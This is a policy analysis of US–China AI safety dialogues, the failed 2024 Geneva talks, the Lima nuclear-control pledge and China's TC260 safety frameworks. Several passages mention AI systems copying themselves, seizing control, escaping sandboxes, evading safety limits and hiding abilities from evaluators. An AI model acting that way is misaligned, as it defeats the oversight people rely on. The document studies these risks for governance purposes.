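The main disagreement is over technical safety work. RAND would rather discuss procedures instead, while IAPS would allow technical work where the findings add little to a model's capabilities, as in research on detecting unusual behaviour. Both rely on judgement, since nobody has measured what past dialogues leaked. Bucknall and colleagues assess only the risks of cooperation, so their favourable view of verification research doesn't show that it would be the most useful subject.

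A dialogue probably adds little to the information that American and Chinese researchers already exchange. Researchers in the two countries write more papers together than those in any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. Guest and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to reveal a discovery can also publish it. But some company researchers know things that nobody has published, and a lead of a few months could matter. Organisers can forbid participants to share technical details or exclude people who work on the most advanced models, though some of those people are among the best placed to change what companies do.

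Help with safety can also encourage recklessness. RAND notes that American officials did not share permissive action links with Pakistan partly because they feared Pakistan would keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness. A Chinese military that trusted its AI more might likewise use it in more dangerous settings. This is a reason for caution in sharing working safety tools, but not in comparing how each country reports accidents.

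### What the law allows

China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations, in force since January 2017, requires a foreign group that wants an office in mainland China to find an approved Chinese sponsor and register with the police. If the group has no office, a Chinese partner must file each temporary activity with the police. The law also bars foreign groups from political activities and from raising money in China, so an organisation like ControlAI could hardly ask Chinese legislators for signatures one by one. Exchanges between universities or scientific institutes come under separate rules, which makes such institutions convenient hosts. Two of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, were partners in the Shanghai meeting.

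American law requires anyone giving an organisation on the Entity List goods, software or technology covered by US export rules to have a licence. Published research is generally exempt, so an American scientist can discuss a published paper with someone from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a listed organisation, but should take legal advice before giving that person unpublished test software. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, so a workshop in California is not automatically safer than one in Beijing. Bucknall and colleagues note that universities may ask researchers to check foreign partners against sanctions lists.

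The listing may also have discouraged contact, as AI Frontiers expected. Three people from the Beijing academy signed the 2024 statement in Beijing and two signed in Venice. After the listing in March 2025, nobody from the academy signed in Shanghai. This could be a coincidence, because the membership changes between meetings. China's proposed export rules could also make its researchers more cautious.

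### Choosing people and preparing a meeting

The report by Guest and colleagues gives the fullest practical guidance. They based their advice on manuals for unofficial diplomacy, their own experience and three sets of earlier scientific meetings. They admit that they had little experience of running AI safety dialogues and chose the examples without a systematic search. Much of the research on these dialogues comes from people with a stake in them. Fynn Heide, who co-wrote the report, also co-founded the Safe AI Forum, and the forum's staff helped write the studies by Bucknall and by Siddiqui.

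They recommend inviting people who are open to new ideas and well connected to the organisations the dialogue should influence. They would also invite people from other countries, so that the meeting doesn't become a contest between China and the United States. But most countries with leading AI experts are American allies, and too many of their citizens could make the Chinese participants feel outnumbered.

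Guest and colleagues want participants to investigate a problem together rather than negotiate, and they suggest technical questions because these more often have answers that both sides can check. They would leave military uses of AI to forums such as the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. When talks stall, a small working group may help. They cite Peter Jones, an experienced organiser of unofficial talks, who suggested that Indian and Pakistani submariners might make progress where a larger group from the two countries could not. In another dialogue, Jones found that each side expected the other to move first because it thought its own politics was messy and the other's well ordered, and pointing this out broke the deadlock.

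Keeping the same people in a dialogue builds trust and saves time, while new people bring new contacts. IDAIS has kept its four founders throughout and changed many of the other participants. Its organisers also visit participants between meetings. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) mentions that Heide took a delegation to see Yao in March 2026, a month before the London meeting.

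Links to government need more care. Guest and colleagues expect most of a dialogue's influence to come from private conversations between participants and their own institutions. But officials may object if they think scientists are conducting foreign policy without permission. In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) recommend leaving two topics to official talks: tests for dangerous capabilities and the spread of AI to non-state actors. They would use Track II for emerging approaches to safety and governance, especially where the two countries may already have common ground. By that standard, the London statement covered topics that belong in official talks.

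### Money, language and independence

Outsiders will ask who pays for a dialogue. The Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides in the Cold War, lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans considered sympathetic to communism. Guest and colleagues therefore recommend funders without strong ties to a political party or to a hard or soft line on China. The Safe AI Forum states that it takes no money from AI companies, but an official in Beijing or Washington would also want to know who does fund it.

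Translation matters even when everyone at a dialogue speaks English, because Chinese officials will probably read the Chinese text of any statement. In the English version of the Ditchley statement, the signatories believed that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, but the Chinese version says that it will. The London statement ends by warning that trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake, while its official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. An organiser who could read both versions closely would have caught these differences. Guest and colleagues recommend interpreters who know machine learning as well as both languages.

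The dialogues have not been fully reciprocal. Of the five meetings, two took place in China, two in England, one in Italy and none in the United States. The organisers describe meetings with Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but none with serving American officials. Chinese participants could reasonably ask why their government hears foreign scientists' warnings in person and the US government does not.

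A dialogue also loses credibility in China if it looks like part of a campaign to hold the country back. An organisation that lobbied in Washington for tighter chip controls would struggle to convince people in Beijing that its safety proposals were not meant to do the same. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, while his employer says that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to make clear how little influence a participant may have over an employer, so that such a conflict does not look like bad faith.

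### Influence and image

The Chinese signatories are at least close to people with the power to act, though sceptics object that the participants themselves have none. Xue Lan advises China's cabinet, and two of the Shanghai signatories worked at CAICT, the research academy under the industry ministry. Even so, the updated safety commitments for Chinese companies that CAICT released the day after the Shanghai meeting show little sign of the dialogue. They commit companies to preventing risks in "frontier fields" but, as Concordia AI observes, do not define those risks. The text may have been ready before the scientists met.

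Meetings between foreign scientists and senior officials are just as hard to assess. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that in Beijing in 2024, the scientists discussed existential risk with officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this is the organisers' description. Around the Shanghai conference in July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, a Politburo member who heads the Party in Shanghai, and Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, although the official summaries do not specify which risks they discussed.

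The critics are right that those summaries record the officials' own commitment to safety, and that China gains prestige when a Nobel laureate listens to it. But Chinese scientists have also signed proposals that would be inconvenient for Chinese companies. The London signatories wanted governments to be able to delay the release of models with dangerous cyber capabilities. They considered this especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall. They also wanted developers of open-weight models to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, so these rules would affect them more than most of their American competitors.

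## The failed Geneva talks of 2024 and the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but produced no joint statement or concrete decisions. Six months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University had reached the same conclusion before either meeting, without committing either government to it. Their dialogue is therefore a good test of whether unofficial talks can prepare official ones.

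### How the meeting came about

The two presidents agreed to the talks in November 2023, when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco. According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, American officials had also hoped for a pledge to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, or at least for formal discussions about it, but got neither. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, kept discussing the nuclear question with Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official, while other officials prepared separately to meet about the risks of advanced AI.

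Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. Their Chinese co-chair was Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to a translation by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. His delegation included people from the CAC, the NDRC, the science and industry ministries and the office of the Party's foreign affairs commission. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry or armed forces.

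The two sides announced different agendas beforehand. An American official quoted in Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) said the talks would focus on risk and safety, "with an emphasis on advanced systems", and would not aim for any particular result. The Chinese foreign ministry's agenda, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), covered the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". Those other issues were bound to include American export controls on chips, but a US official had told the South China Morning Post (2024) that Washington's technology protection policies were not up for negotiation.

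### Two accounts of one meeting

The day after the meeting, each government published a summary. The table compares the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) with the Chinese summary in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
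| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Risks | Each side explained its approach to AI safety and risk management | Each side explained its view of the risks and its measures to govern AI |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" against Chinese AI |
| Global rules | A global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A global framework and standards, with the United Nations as the main channel |
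| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed at Woodside |

Neither account mentions loss of control. Each also leaves out the other side's complaint, so someone who read only one would think only one government had raised a grievance.

The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four people who were in the room and recalled that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese dismissed its worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. In an NPR interview published by WVIA as *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Center said his counterparts were courteous but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage".

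It is hard to tell whether the Chinese officials really thought the danger was far-fetched. Sullivan believes they did, because China was focused on using AI in its economy and saw talk of misaligned systems as abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and went to Geneva, doubts that China was as ignorant of the risks as it claimed, since Chinese technologists follow American AI closely. Both could be right, because what a researcher at a Beijing laboratory knows may never reach a diplomat who works on North America. Both men are American, and no Chinese participant has given a comparably frank account.

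The Americans also raised political issues. Before the meeting, they had said they would bring up the Chinese military's use of AI. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, their complaint about misuse probably also referred to surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and they had to raise these issues partly for voters at home in an election year.

### Why it went badly

Ryan Hass, a former American official who handled China policy and now works at Brookings, called the meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He said it was diplomatically unprepared and that the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve. In *AI*, Sun and Zhang (2024), two researchers at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, also list inconsistent expectations among the official dialogue's three main problems, along with politicised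 topics and a tendency for bilateral quarrels to crowd out urgent risks. Hass and the Tsinghua center both help run an unofficial dialogue that could do the missing preparation, so they have some interest in this diagnosis, but the agendas the two sides announced before the meeting independently support it.

China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) mentions months of preparation, but that work led up to the presidents' decision to hold talks. The two governments could have prepared that decision thoroughly without agreeing on the purpose of the talks, so the article doesn't necessarily contradict Hass.

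Whether Hass's harsh word is fair also depends on what one expected of the talks. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), written in Singapore a week afterwards, observed that both countries had set low expectations and treated meeting at all as a good sign. Sullivan has since written that the meeting identified critical areas of risk for further work, although he does not name them. The talks did badly even by this modest standard, because the exchange of views was meant to guide later rounds and none followed.

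A second explanation is that China sent the wrong people. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Washington sent leading technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chips. The delegation lists support about half of this. China did put regional diplomats in charge, rather than the arms control department that negotiates on AI elsewhere, and Geopolitechs inferred that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with the United States, much like earlier talks on climate. But the CAC, which can make companies test their models, also attended, as did three other agencies that matter for AI policy. Only the participants can say whether the people those agencies sent knew much about frontier models, and so far only Americans have commented.

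The change of administration in Washington helps explain why the dialogue did not resume in 2025, but it came too late to explain what happened in May 2024 or why no second round took place that autumn. Sullivan and Wang agreed in August to arrange a second round, according to a Chinese press release translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The round never took place, although Biden still had almost five months in office. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that they were far more laissez-faire and did not seem very interested.

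These explanations leave out most of the substance of the dispute. China wanted to talk about export controls, which the United States would not discuss changing. Better preparation would have revealed this in advance, and the two sides might then have left the subject to other officials, but the underlying suspicion would have remained. Sullivan thinks Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. Sun and Zhang argue from the Chinese side that the United States cannot hold a friendly dialogue on AI while suppressing China's AI industry, and that doing both makes China less willing to cooperate.

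### One sentence in Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi met for the last time on 16 November 2024, in Lima. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) states that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The first Chinese summary, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same sentence but uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed". The White House readout also states that military AI requires prudence and responsibility. The first Chinese summary omits this, but a fuller one that the ministry issued less than four hours later, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), includes it.

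The sentence about nuclear weapons does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", but it appears in a paragraph about AI, and Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the meaning clear by adding "instead of AI".

Read strictly, the two leaders' statement commits each country to the principle that a person, not a machine, decides whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Neither published version provides for inspections, reports or penalties. One of the two leaders was about to leave office. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter asked Sullivan whether Trump would carry out the understanding, and he answered that he had no assurances.

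The strength of the Lima principle depends on what counts as "the decision". In 2022 the United States had promised on its own to keep a human involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence doesn't mention informing or executing. Suppose an AI system reports incoming missiles, and a leader with ten minutes to respond believes it and orders a launch. This would satisfy the Lima principle because a human made the decision, even if nobody had time to check the warning. The 2022 American promise would also require a person to be involved in producing that warning. "Control" is just as vague, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds may have very little of it. Specialists in China have noticed the omission. The risks of AI in early-warning and command systems were one of the first topics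 in *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua CISS.

The sentence was harder to agree on than it looks. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, says it took more than a year to negotiate, though he told Amanpour and Company it took nearly a year. Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing to it would show China differing from its partner. Other states were wary too, and in 2023 the United States removed a nuclear clause from its political declaration on military AI so that more countries would endorse the rest. A reporter in Lima pointed out that China had recently declined to sign a text from a meeting in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Asked what had changed, Sullivan said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and now there was one.

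The reasons for the success are therefore partly guesswork, but a comparison with Geneva suggests several. The sentence required almost no concessions from either side. Sullivan saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons to an AI system, and the United States had already made a broader promise. China gave up no chips, models or market. The text was also short enough for Sullivan and Wang, who both spoke for their leaders, to work on it over many months. In Geneva, officials from about nine agencies had one day to discuss all of AI. The sentence was also narrower than the American formula, which may have helped, since a government can keep human control over a launch and still automate much of what leads up to it.

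Both countries gave up little by making the pledge, which also limits how much one can learn from it. In 2023 Lawfare suggested that China might have found the pledge less attractive because it came without any American concession, and that people tend to undervalue an offer because an adversary makes it. A year later China accepted much the same offer, so neither obstacle prevented an agreement. But McGuire calls nuclear weapons "a class of one", because he sees no other military capability where both countries would willingly do without AI.

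### What Brookings and Tsinghua did

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, headed by the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The participants discuss how armed forces should use AI systems, whereas the scientists who drew up red lines in Beijing considered what such systems should never be able to do. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the Geneva meeting, describes teams of experts who met regularly in neutral countries with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, but it does not name the members. Two who have spoken in public are R. David Edelman, a former American official who worked on cybersecurity, and Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, who appeared on stage with him at a United Nations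 conference in 2026.

At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed the first six entries in a glossary: weapons systems, unmanned systems, autonomy and automation, autonomous weapons systems, lethality, and human-machine interaction. They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published, rather than trying to write shared ones, so that each team could see what the other meant. This is a sensible way to deal with words such as *anquan*, because it lets negotiators see disagreements that a compromise definition could hide. But the two governments still have no common term to put in an agreement.

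Working through scenarios is a natural next step, because people who disagree about what a term means may still agree on how to handle a specific situation. Sun and Zhang recommend that official talks use case studies and discuss how each side would respond in specific situations. They also recommend that Track II experts meet before each official round to identify points of agreement and disagreement, and again afterwards to review the round.

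By early 2024 the teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, including the rules that armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. They also agreed that such weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. They suggested topics for the two governments to discuss, including AI-assisted attacks on hospitals and power grids, AI help with dangerous pathogens, and a channel for clarifying where a deepfake came from.

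### Did it prepare the ground for Lima?

Brookings published the teams' view on nuclear decisions before Geneva, and the presidents endorsed a very similar principle in November. The wording also suggests a possible link. Both the teams' version and the Lima sentence cover only the decision itself, whereas the 2022 American promise also covers the actions that inform the decision and carry it out.

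But the idea need not have come from the dialogue. The United States held the position by 2022. In June 2023 Sullivan said in a speech that the administration would seek a global accord against letting AI authorise a nuclear strike without a human, as reported in Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. In May 2024, the month of the Geneva meeting, a State Department official publicly urged China to match the American commitment. Sullivan's short phrase about authorising the use of nuclear weapons is as close to the Lima sentence as the experts' version is. In a 2026 account of the negotiation, he called Track II discussions valuable in general but did not credit them with any part in the result.

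If the dialogue had an effect, it was probably in Beijing. Chinese experts who had discussed the principle with Americans for years could have told the foreign ministry, where Fu Ying once worked, that it was not a trap, and the ministry would have had reason to listen. This is plausible, but nobody has produced evidence that it happened. Brookings claims only that the teams worked discreetly, partly to help the governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. Edelman adds that such talks are useful because governments have "total deniability" about what comes out of them, which also makes their influence hard to document.

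The Geneva talks are evidence against the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue having a strong effect on official talks. The dialogue had been running for about five years, and its organisers had just recommended that officials discuss military AI. Neither government sent anyone from its military, and the two sides then disagreed about what the meeting was for. Anything the experts had learned about each other's expectations did not shape the agenda.

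### Interest without trust

Edelman describes the dialogue as a matter "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Neither government wants to stumble into a war because of a machine, or wants terrorists to use AI to make a pathogen or attack a power grid. He compares this with the Cold War, when Americans and Soviets discussed nuclear dangers without believing each other. Hass warns that progress is uneven, and that several meetings may seem fruitless before one produces results. That is probably true of most diplomacy, but it also lets supporters explain away any number of fruitless meetings.

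Some former officials defend official talks for reasons that require even less goodwill. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argues in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that talking helps Washington see China's successes and failures with AI. She adds that a country that stops talking loses the chance to understand the other's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may persuade a hawk in Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials who read it a good reason to say as little as possible.

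McGuire accepts that both countries would suffer if a terrorist built a biological weapon with AI, but he thinks China's leaders care more about not falling further behind the United States, so they will treat a safety dialogue as a way to get technology. He would keep the talks strictly to safety and tighten export controls at the same time, until the American lead frightens China into serious negotiation. In the short run, this would aggravate the grievance that took over the Geneva meeting. His historical example also does not quite fit. He points out that Washington and Moscow signed their first nuclear agreements nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but that crisis frightened both sides, while his proposal would put pressure only on China.

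Sullivan objects to relying on unofficial talks because he thinks nothing can replace direct contact between governments. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* takes nearly the opposite view, that political constraints will hold back official talks and that unofficial ones could achieve much more. Experts in unofficial talks can explore more subjects, but only a president could have made the commitment given in Lima.

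Center says that more Chinese researchers take the risks seriously than in 2024, and that China's leaders speak about them a little more openly. He still advises American negotiators to have a way to "test, press and verify" anything China agrees to. The Lima understanding would not meet that standard, because neither military is likely to open its nuclear command system to the other. It may hold anyway, since neither leader would gain much by letting a machine start a nuclear war. An agreement to hold back a powerful and profitable model would lack that protection, so the demand for verification would be much harder to dismiss.

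## How loss of control entered China's AI safety standards

On 9 September 2024, the Chinese standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, which included the worry about runaway AI. Four months earlier, Chinese officials in Geneva had dismissed the same worry as academic when Americans raised it. TC260 published version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026.

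### From one sentence to a principle

Version 1.0 lists 26 risks and puts loss of control last, just after AI's effects on employment and on people's views about having children. It describes this risk in a single sentence, saying that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, "become self-aware" and attempt "to seize control from humans". A table at the end gives a remedy for each risk, and for this one it calls for emergency controls on AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive sectors. These would help if a system running a power grid failed, but not if a model had copied itself out of a developer's laboratory.

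TC260 added "prevent loss of control" (防范失控) to the framework's governing principles in version 2.0, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the other main additions. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains the new grading system.

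| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | One sentence, with emergency controls for sensitive sectors | A governing principle, with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations |
| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | AI could help non-experts design, obtain and use them | Terrorists could also get the knowledge from models that look up documents |
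| Grading | A call for tiers, and for registering systems above an unspecified threshold of computing and reasoning capacity | Five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious" |
| Open-source models | Encouragement to share technology | A warning that they make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models" |

Version 2.0 gave weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI more prominence and set out more detailed countermeasures, but both dangers were already in version 1.0. TC260 also carried over its main remedy for weapons, which is to keep sensitive data about them out of training sets. Some commentators have made version 2.0 sound newer than it was. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that it had brought existential risks "into policy considerations", and gave these two dangers as examples.

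The grading system has a weakness in assessing loss of control. It grades a risk by how intelligent the AI system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A very capable model that its developer is still testing has hardly any users and no application yet, so a regulator who weighted the three factors equally might grade its risk too low. The American break-ins of summer 2026 happened during such tests.

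In the English text of version 1.0, "loss of control" refers to AI in areas such as transport and medicine failing after improper use or an attack. In the weapons passage of version 2.0, it refers to people losing control over knowledge of weapons. Neither passage is about an AI system escaping human direction. The Chinese term, *shikong* (失控), is no more precise. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing. The glossary's own definition covers both people losing the ability to steer a machine and a machine no longer working as its rules or users require, such as a robot with a faulty sensor.

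TC260 updated the list of risks and the countermeasures in version 3.0 of the framework, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The official notice repeats the earlier aim of AI that is 安全可控 ("safe/secure and controllable") and does not mention loss of control. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) highlighted the framework's coverage of AI agents.

### How guidance becomes a requirement

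Companies don't have to follow the framework. The CAC, which oversees this work, called version 2.0 a "technical document" when announcing it, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The framework matters because TC260 uses it to decide which standards to write. Companies may not sell products or services that fall short of a mandatory national standard (GB). They have to follow a recommended standard (GB/T) only if something else, such as a regulation or a contract, requires it.

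Four months after version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) noted that technical standards plans from that period included frontier risks. Some of the planned standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help turn its grading system into a formal standard.

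In March 2026 TC260 began recruiting members for a working group on AI safety, WG9, whose job includes proposing a system of AI safety standards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership*. Until then a group that also handled quantum computing had done most of this work. WG9's chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI reports that he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the first meeting. His deputies come from bodies including CNCERT, the cybersecurity coordinator, and a research institute of the police ministry. TC260's chairman is a deputy director of the CAC, as a meeting agenda published by SESEC (2026) shows, so WG9 gives people who study frontier risks a direct connection to the agency that can make tests compulsory.

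By May the group had 16 proposed national standards to discuss, and more than 350 people attended its second meeting, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). The table shows what the most relevant documents required by late 2026. The information on AI agents comes from a Reuters report in The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

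| Document | Force | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding regulation | A security assessment before release, for services that could influence public opinion |
| GB/T 45654-2025, basic safety requirements (in force November 2025) | Recommended, but supplies criteria for that assessment | Checks for 31 risks involving content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability |
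| Emergency response guidelines (September 2025) | Voluntary | Plans for ten kinds of incident at four levels of severity |
| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | Joint policy of the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry | Better ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, including "operational loss of control" |
| AI agent safety standard | Mandatory once in force | Still in draft |

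China's trial rules on AI ethics reviews also require developers of highly autonomous decision-making systems for safety-critical uses to have experts review those systems, according to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*. But the tests that companies had to run before release still dealt mainly with content. In June 2026 Zhang and colleagues were urging regulators to require evaluations of catastrophic risks and to make frontier developers adopt safety policies.

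Even the existing standard may be hard to enforce. CSET's translators doubted that regulators could enforce the stricter measures in the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how often they update their models.

### Possible routes of influence

The most obvious route into the standards is through Chinese scientists. Six months before version 1.0, the scientists who met in Beijing had drawn red lines against AI that copies itself or unduly increases its power, and TC260's sentence mentions self-replication and the search for power. But it also mentions self-awareness, which the red lines do not, so the drafters did not simply copy them. The drafters also had a Chinese precedent in the science ministry's 2021 principles on human control.

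China's planning for AI emergencies may have drawn on both foreign and domestic sources. In September 2024 Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and others signed the Venice statement, asking governments to prepare for AI emergencies. Three months later TC260 published draft guidelines on emergency response. The signatories may have helped put the subject on the agenda, but the guidelines follow the four phases of China's emergency law, from prevention to reconstruction.

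The safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 closely mirrors the one that developers from around the world made in Seoul that May, according to AI Frontiers. The companies promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including with "alignment checks". The law already required many of them to do part of this, because the CAC had mandated security assessments since 2023. Five more companies joined when CnAISDA's members presented an updated version in July 2025. The update added a promise to assess the "abuse" of AI in frontier fields, which covers misuse but not loss of control.

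The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the same month, has yellow lines as well as red ones. A model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and more oversight before work continues. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to limits on further development or release. One red line for biology is lowering the barriers to obtaining and spreading harmful agents. The framework names two sets of test questions, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, for measuring how close a model is to that line.

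TC260 published version 2.0 only two months later, but its grades also depend on how people use a model, whereas the Shanghai framework's depend only on what the model can do. This difference is some evidence that TC260 did not copy the framework directly in 2025. The connection has been much closer since Zhou, whose laboratory co-wrote the Shanghai framework, took charge of WG9.

Events abroad may have influenced officials more than any advocate did. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for vigilance over frontier models that escape sandboxes (closed test environments), evade safety limits and attack real systems. That description closely matches what OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that summer. Two weeks later the security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models, including Mythos, could endanger China's critical infrastructure. He was worried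 about a foreign threat and did not need to be persuaded of a theory about misaligned AI.

### What Concordia AI does

Concordia AI is a research group and social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore. Its founder, Brian Tse, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and prioritise them differently. The group's English newsletter explains Chinese policy to foreigners, and it brings foreign scientists to speak to Chinese audiences in Shanghai. At its July 2026 forum there, Yoshua Bengio and the American policy scholar Alondra Nelson spoke alongside Zhou and Xue.

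Concordia AI also tests models, so it can show Chinese developers test results in addition to warning them about risks. It says its monitoring in early 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In an August update, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

A China-based group has practical advantages over a foreign one. It can work all year with a state-backed laboratory, whereas Chinese law restricts what foreign groups can do. Its staff can explain a risk in terms that Chinese regulators already use, such as emergency response. Officials are also less likely to suspect that its advice is meant to hold China back. This probably matters most when the group recommends something burdensome, such as delaying a release.

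These advantages depend on good relations with Chinese institutions, so Concordia AI could hardly campaign against the government as ControlAI does in Britain. It also takes part in the work it describes, which matters to foreign readers who rely on its accounts. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* credited version 1.0 with "substantial treatment" of frontier risks. That description fits the coverage of cyberattacks and weapons but overstates the coverage of loss of control, which is a single sentence.

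### Outside influence or domestic motives

The Communist Party has its own reasons to worry about loss of control. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's. A government that has spent years controlling online content would probably want a way to shut AI down even without foreign advice. Geopolitechs adds that the government has become more cautious about AI rules and that much of the academic debate seems to have had little influence on policy.

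In 2025, Carnegie Endowment researchers took a speech by Xi as a sign that CnAISDA's experts might be influencing the leadership. The speech could equally be a sign that the leadership already shared the experts' concern and found them useful. Hong told China Daily that version 2.0 brought China further into line with international norms. His comment shows that Chinese drafters pay attention to foreign texts, but not that those texts changed anyone's mind.

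Successive drafts, with the comments on each, would be better evidence because they would show who proposed a clause and when. The content of the coming standards would also help. Domestic motives are enough to explain a standard that requires an off switch, a log of an agent's actions and human approval of important decisions. They are a weaker explanation for a test of whether a model hides its abilities from evaluators, because that idea comes mainly from international research and does little for censorship or economic growth. If WG9 adopted such a test, with thresholds like those in the Shanghai framework, the scientists' influence would be by far the most likely explanation.

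### How to read a Chinese policy text

In July 2024, a plenum (a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee) called for AI safety supervision. Few Party bodies are more senior, but the phrase was short and undefined, and it appeared alongside subjects such as food safety. Some Western readers still took it as proof that Xi feared a catastrophe. Many observers expected an institute that would test frontier models, but as AI Frontiers notes, the government instead created the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).

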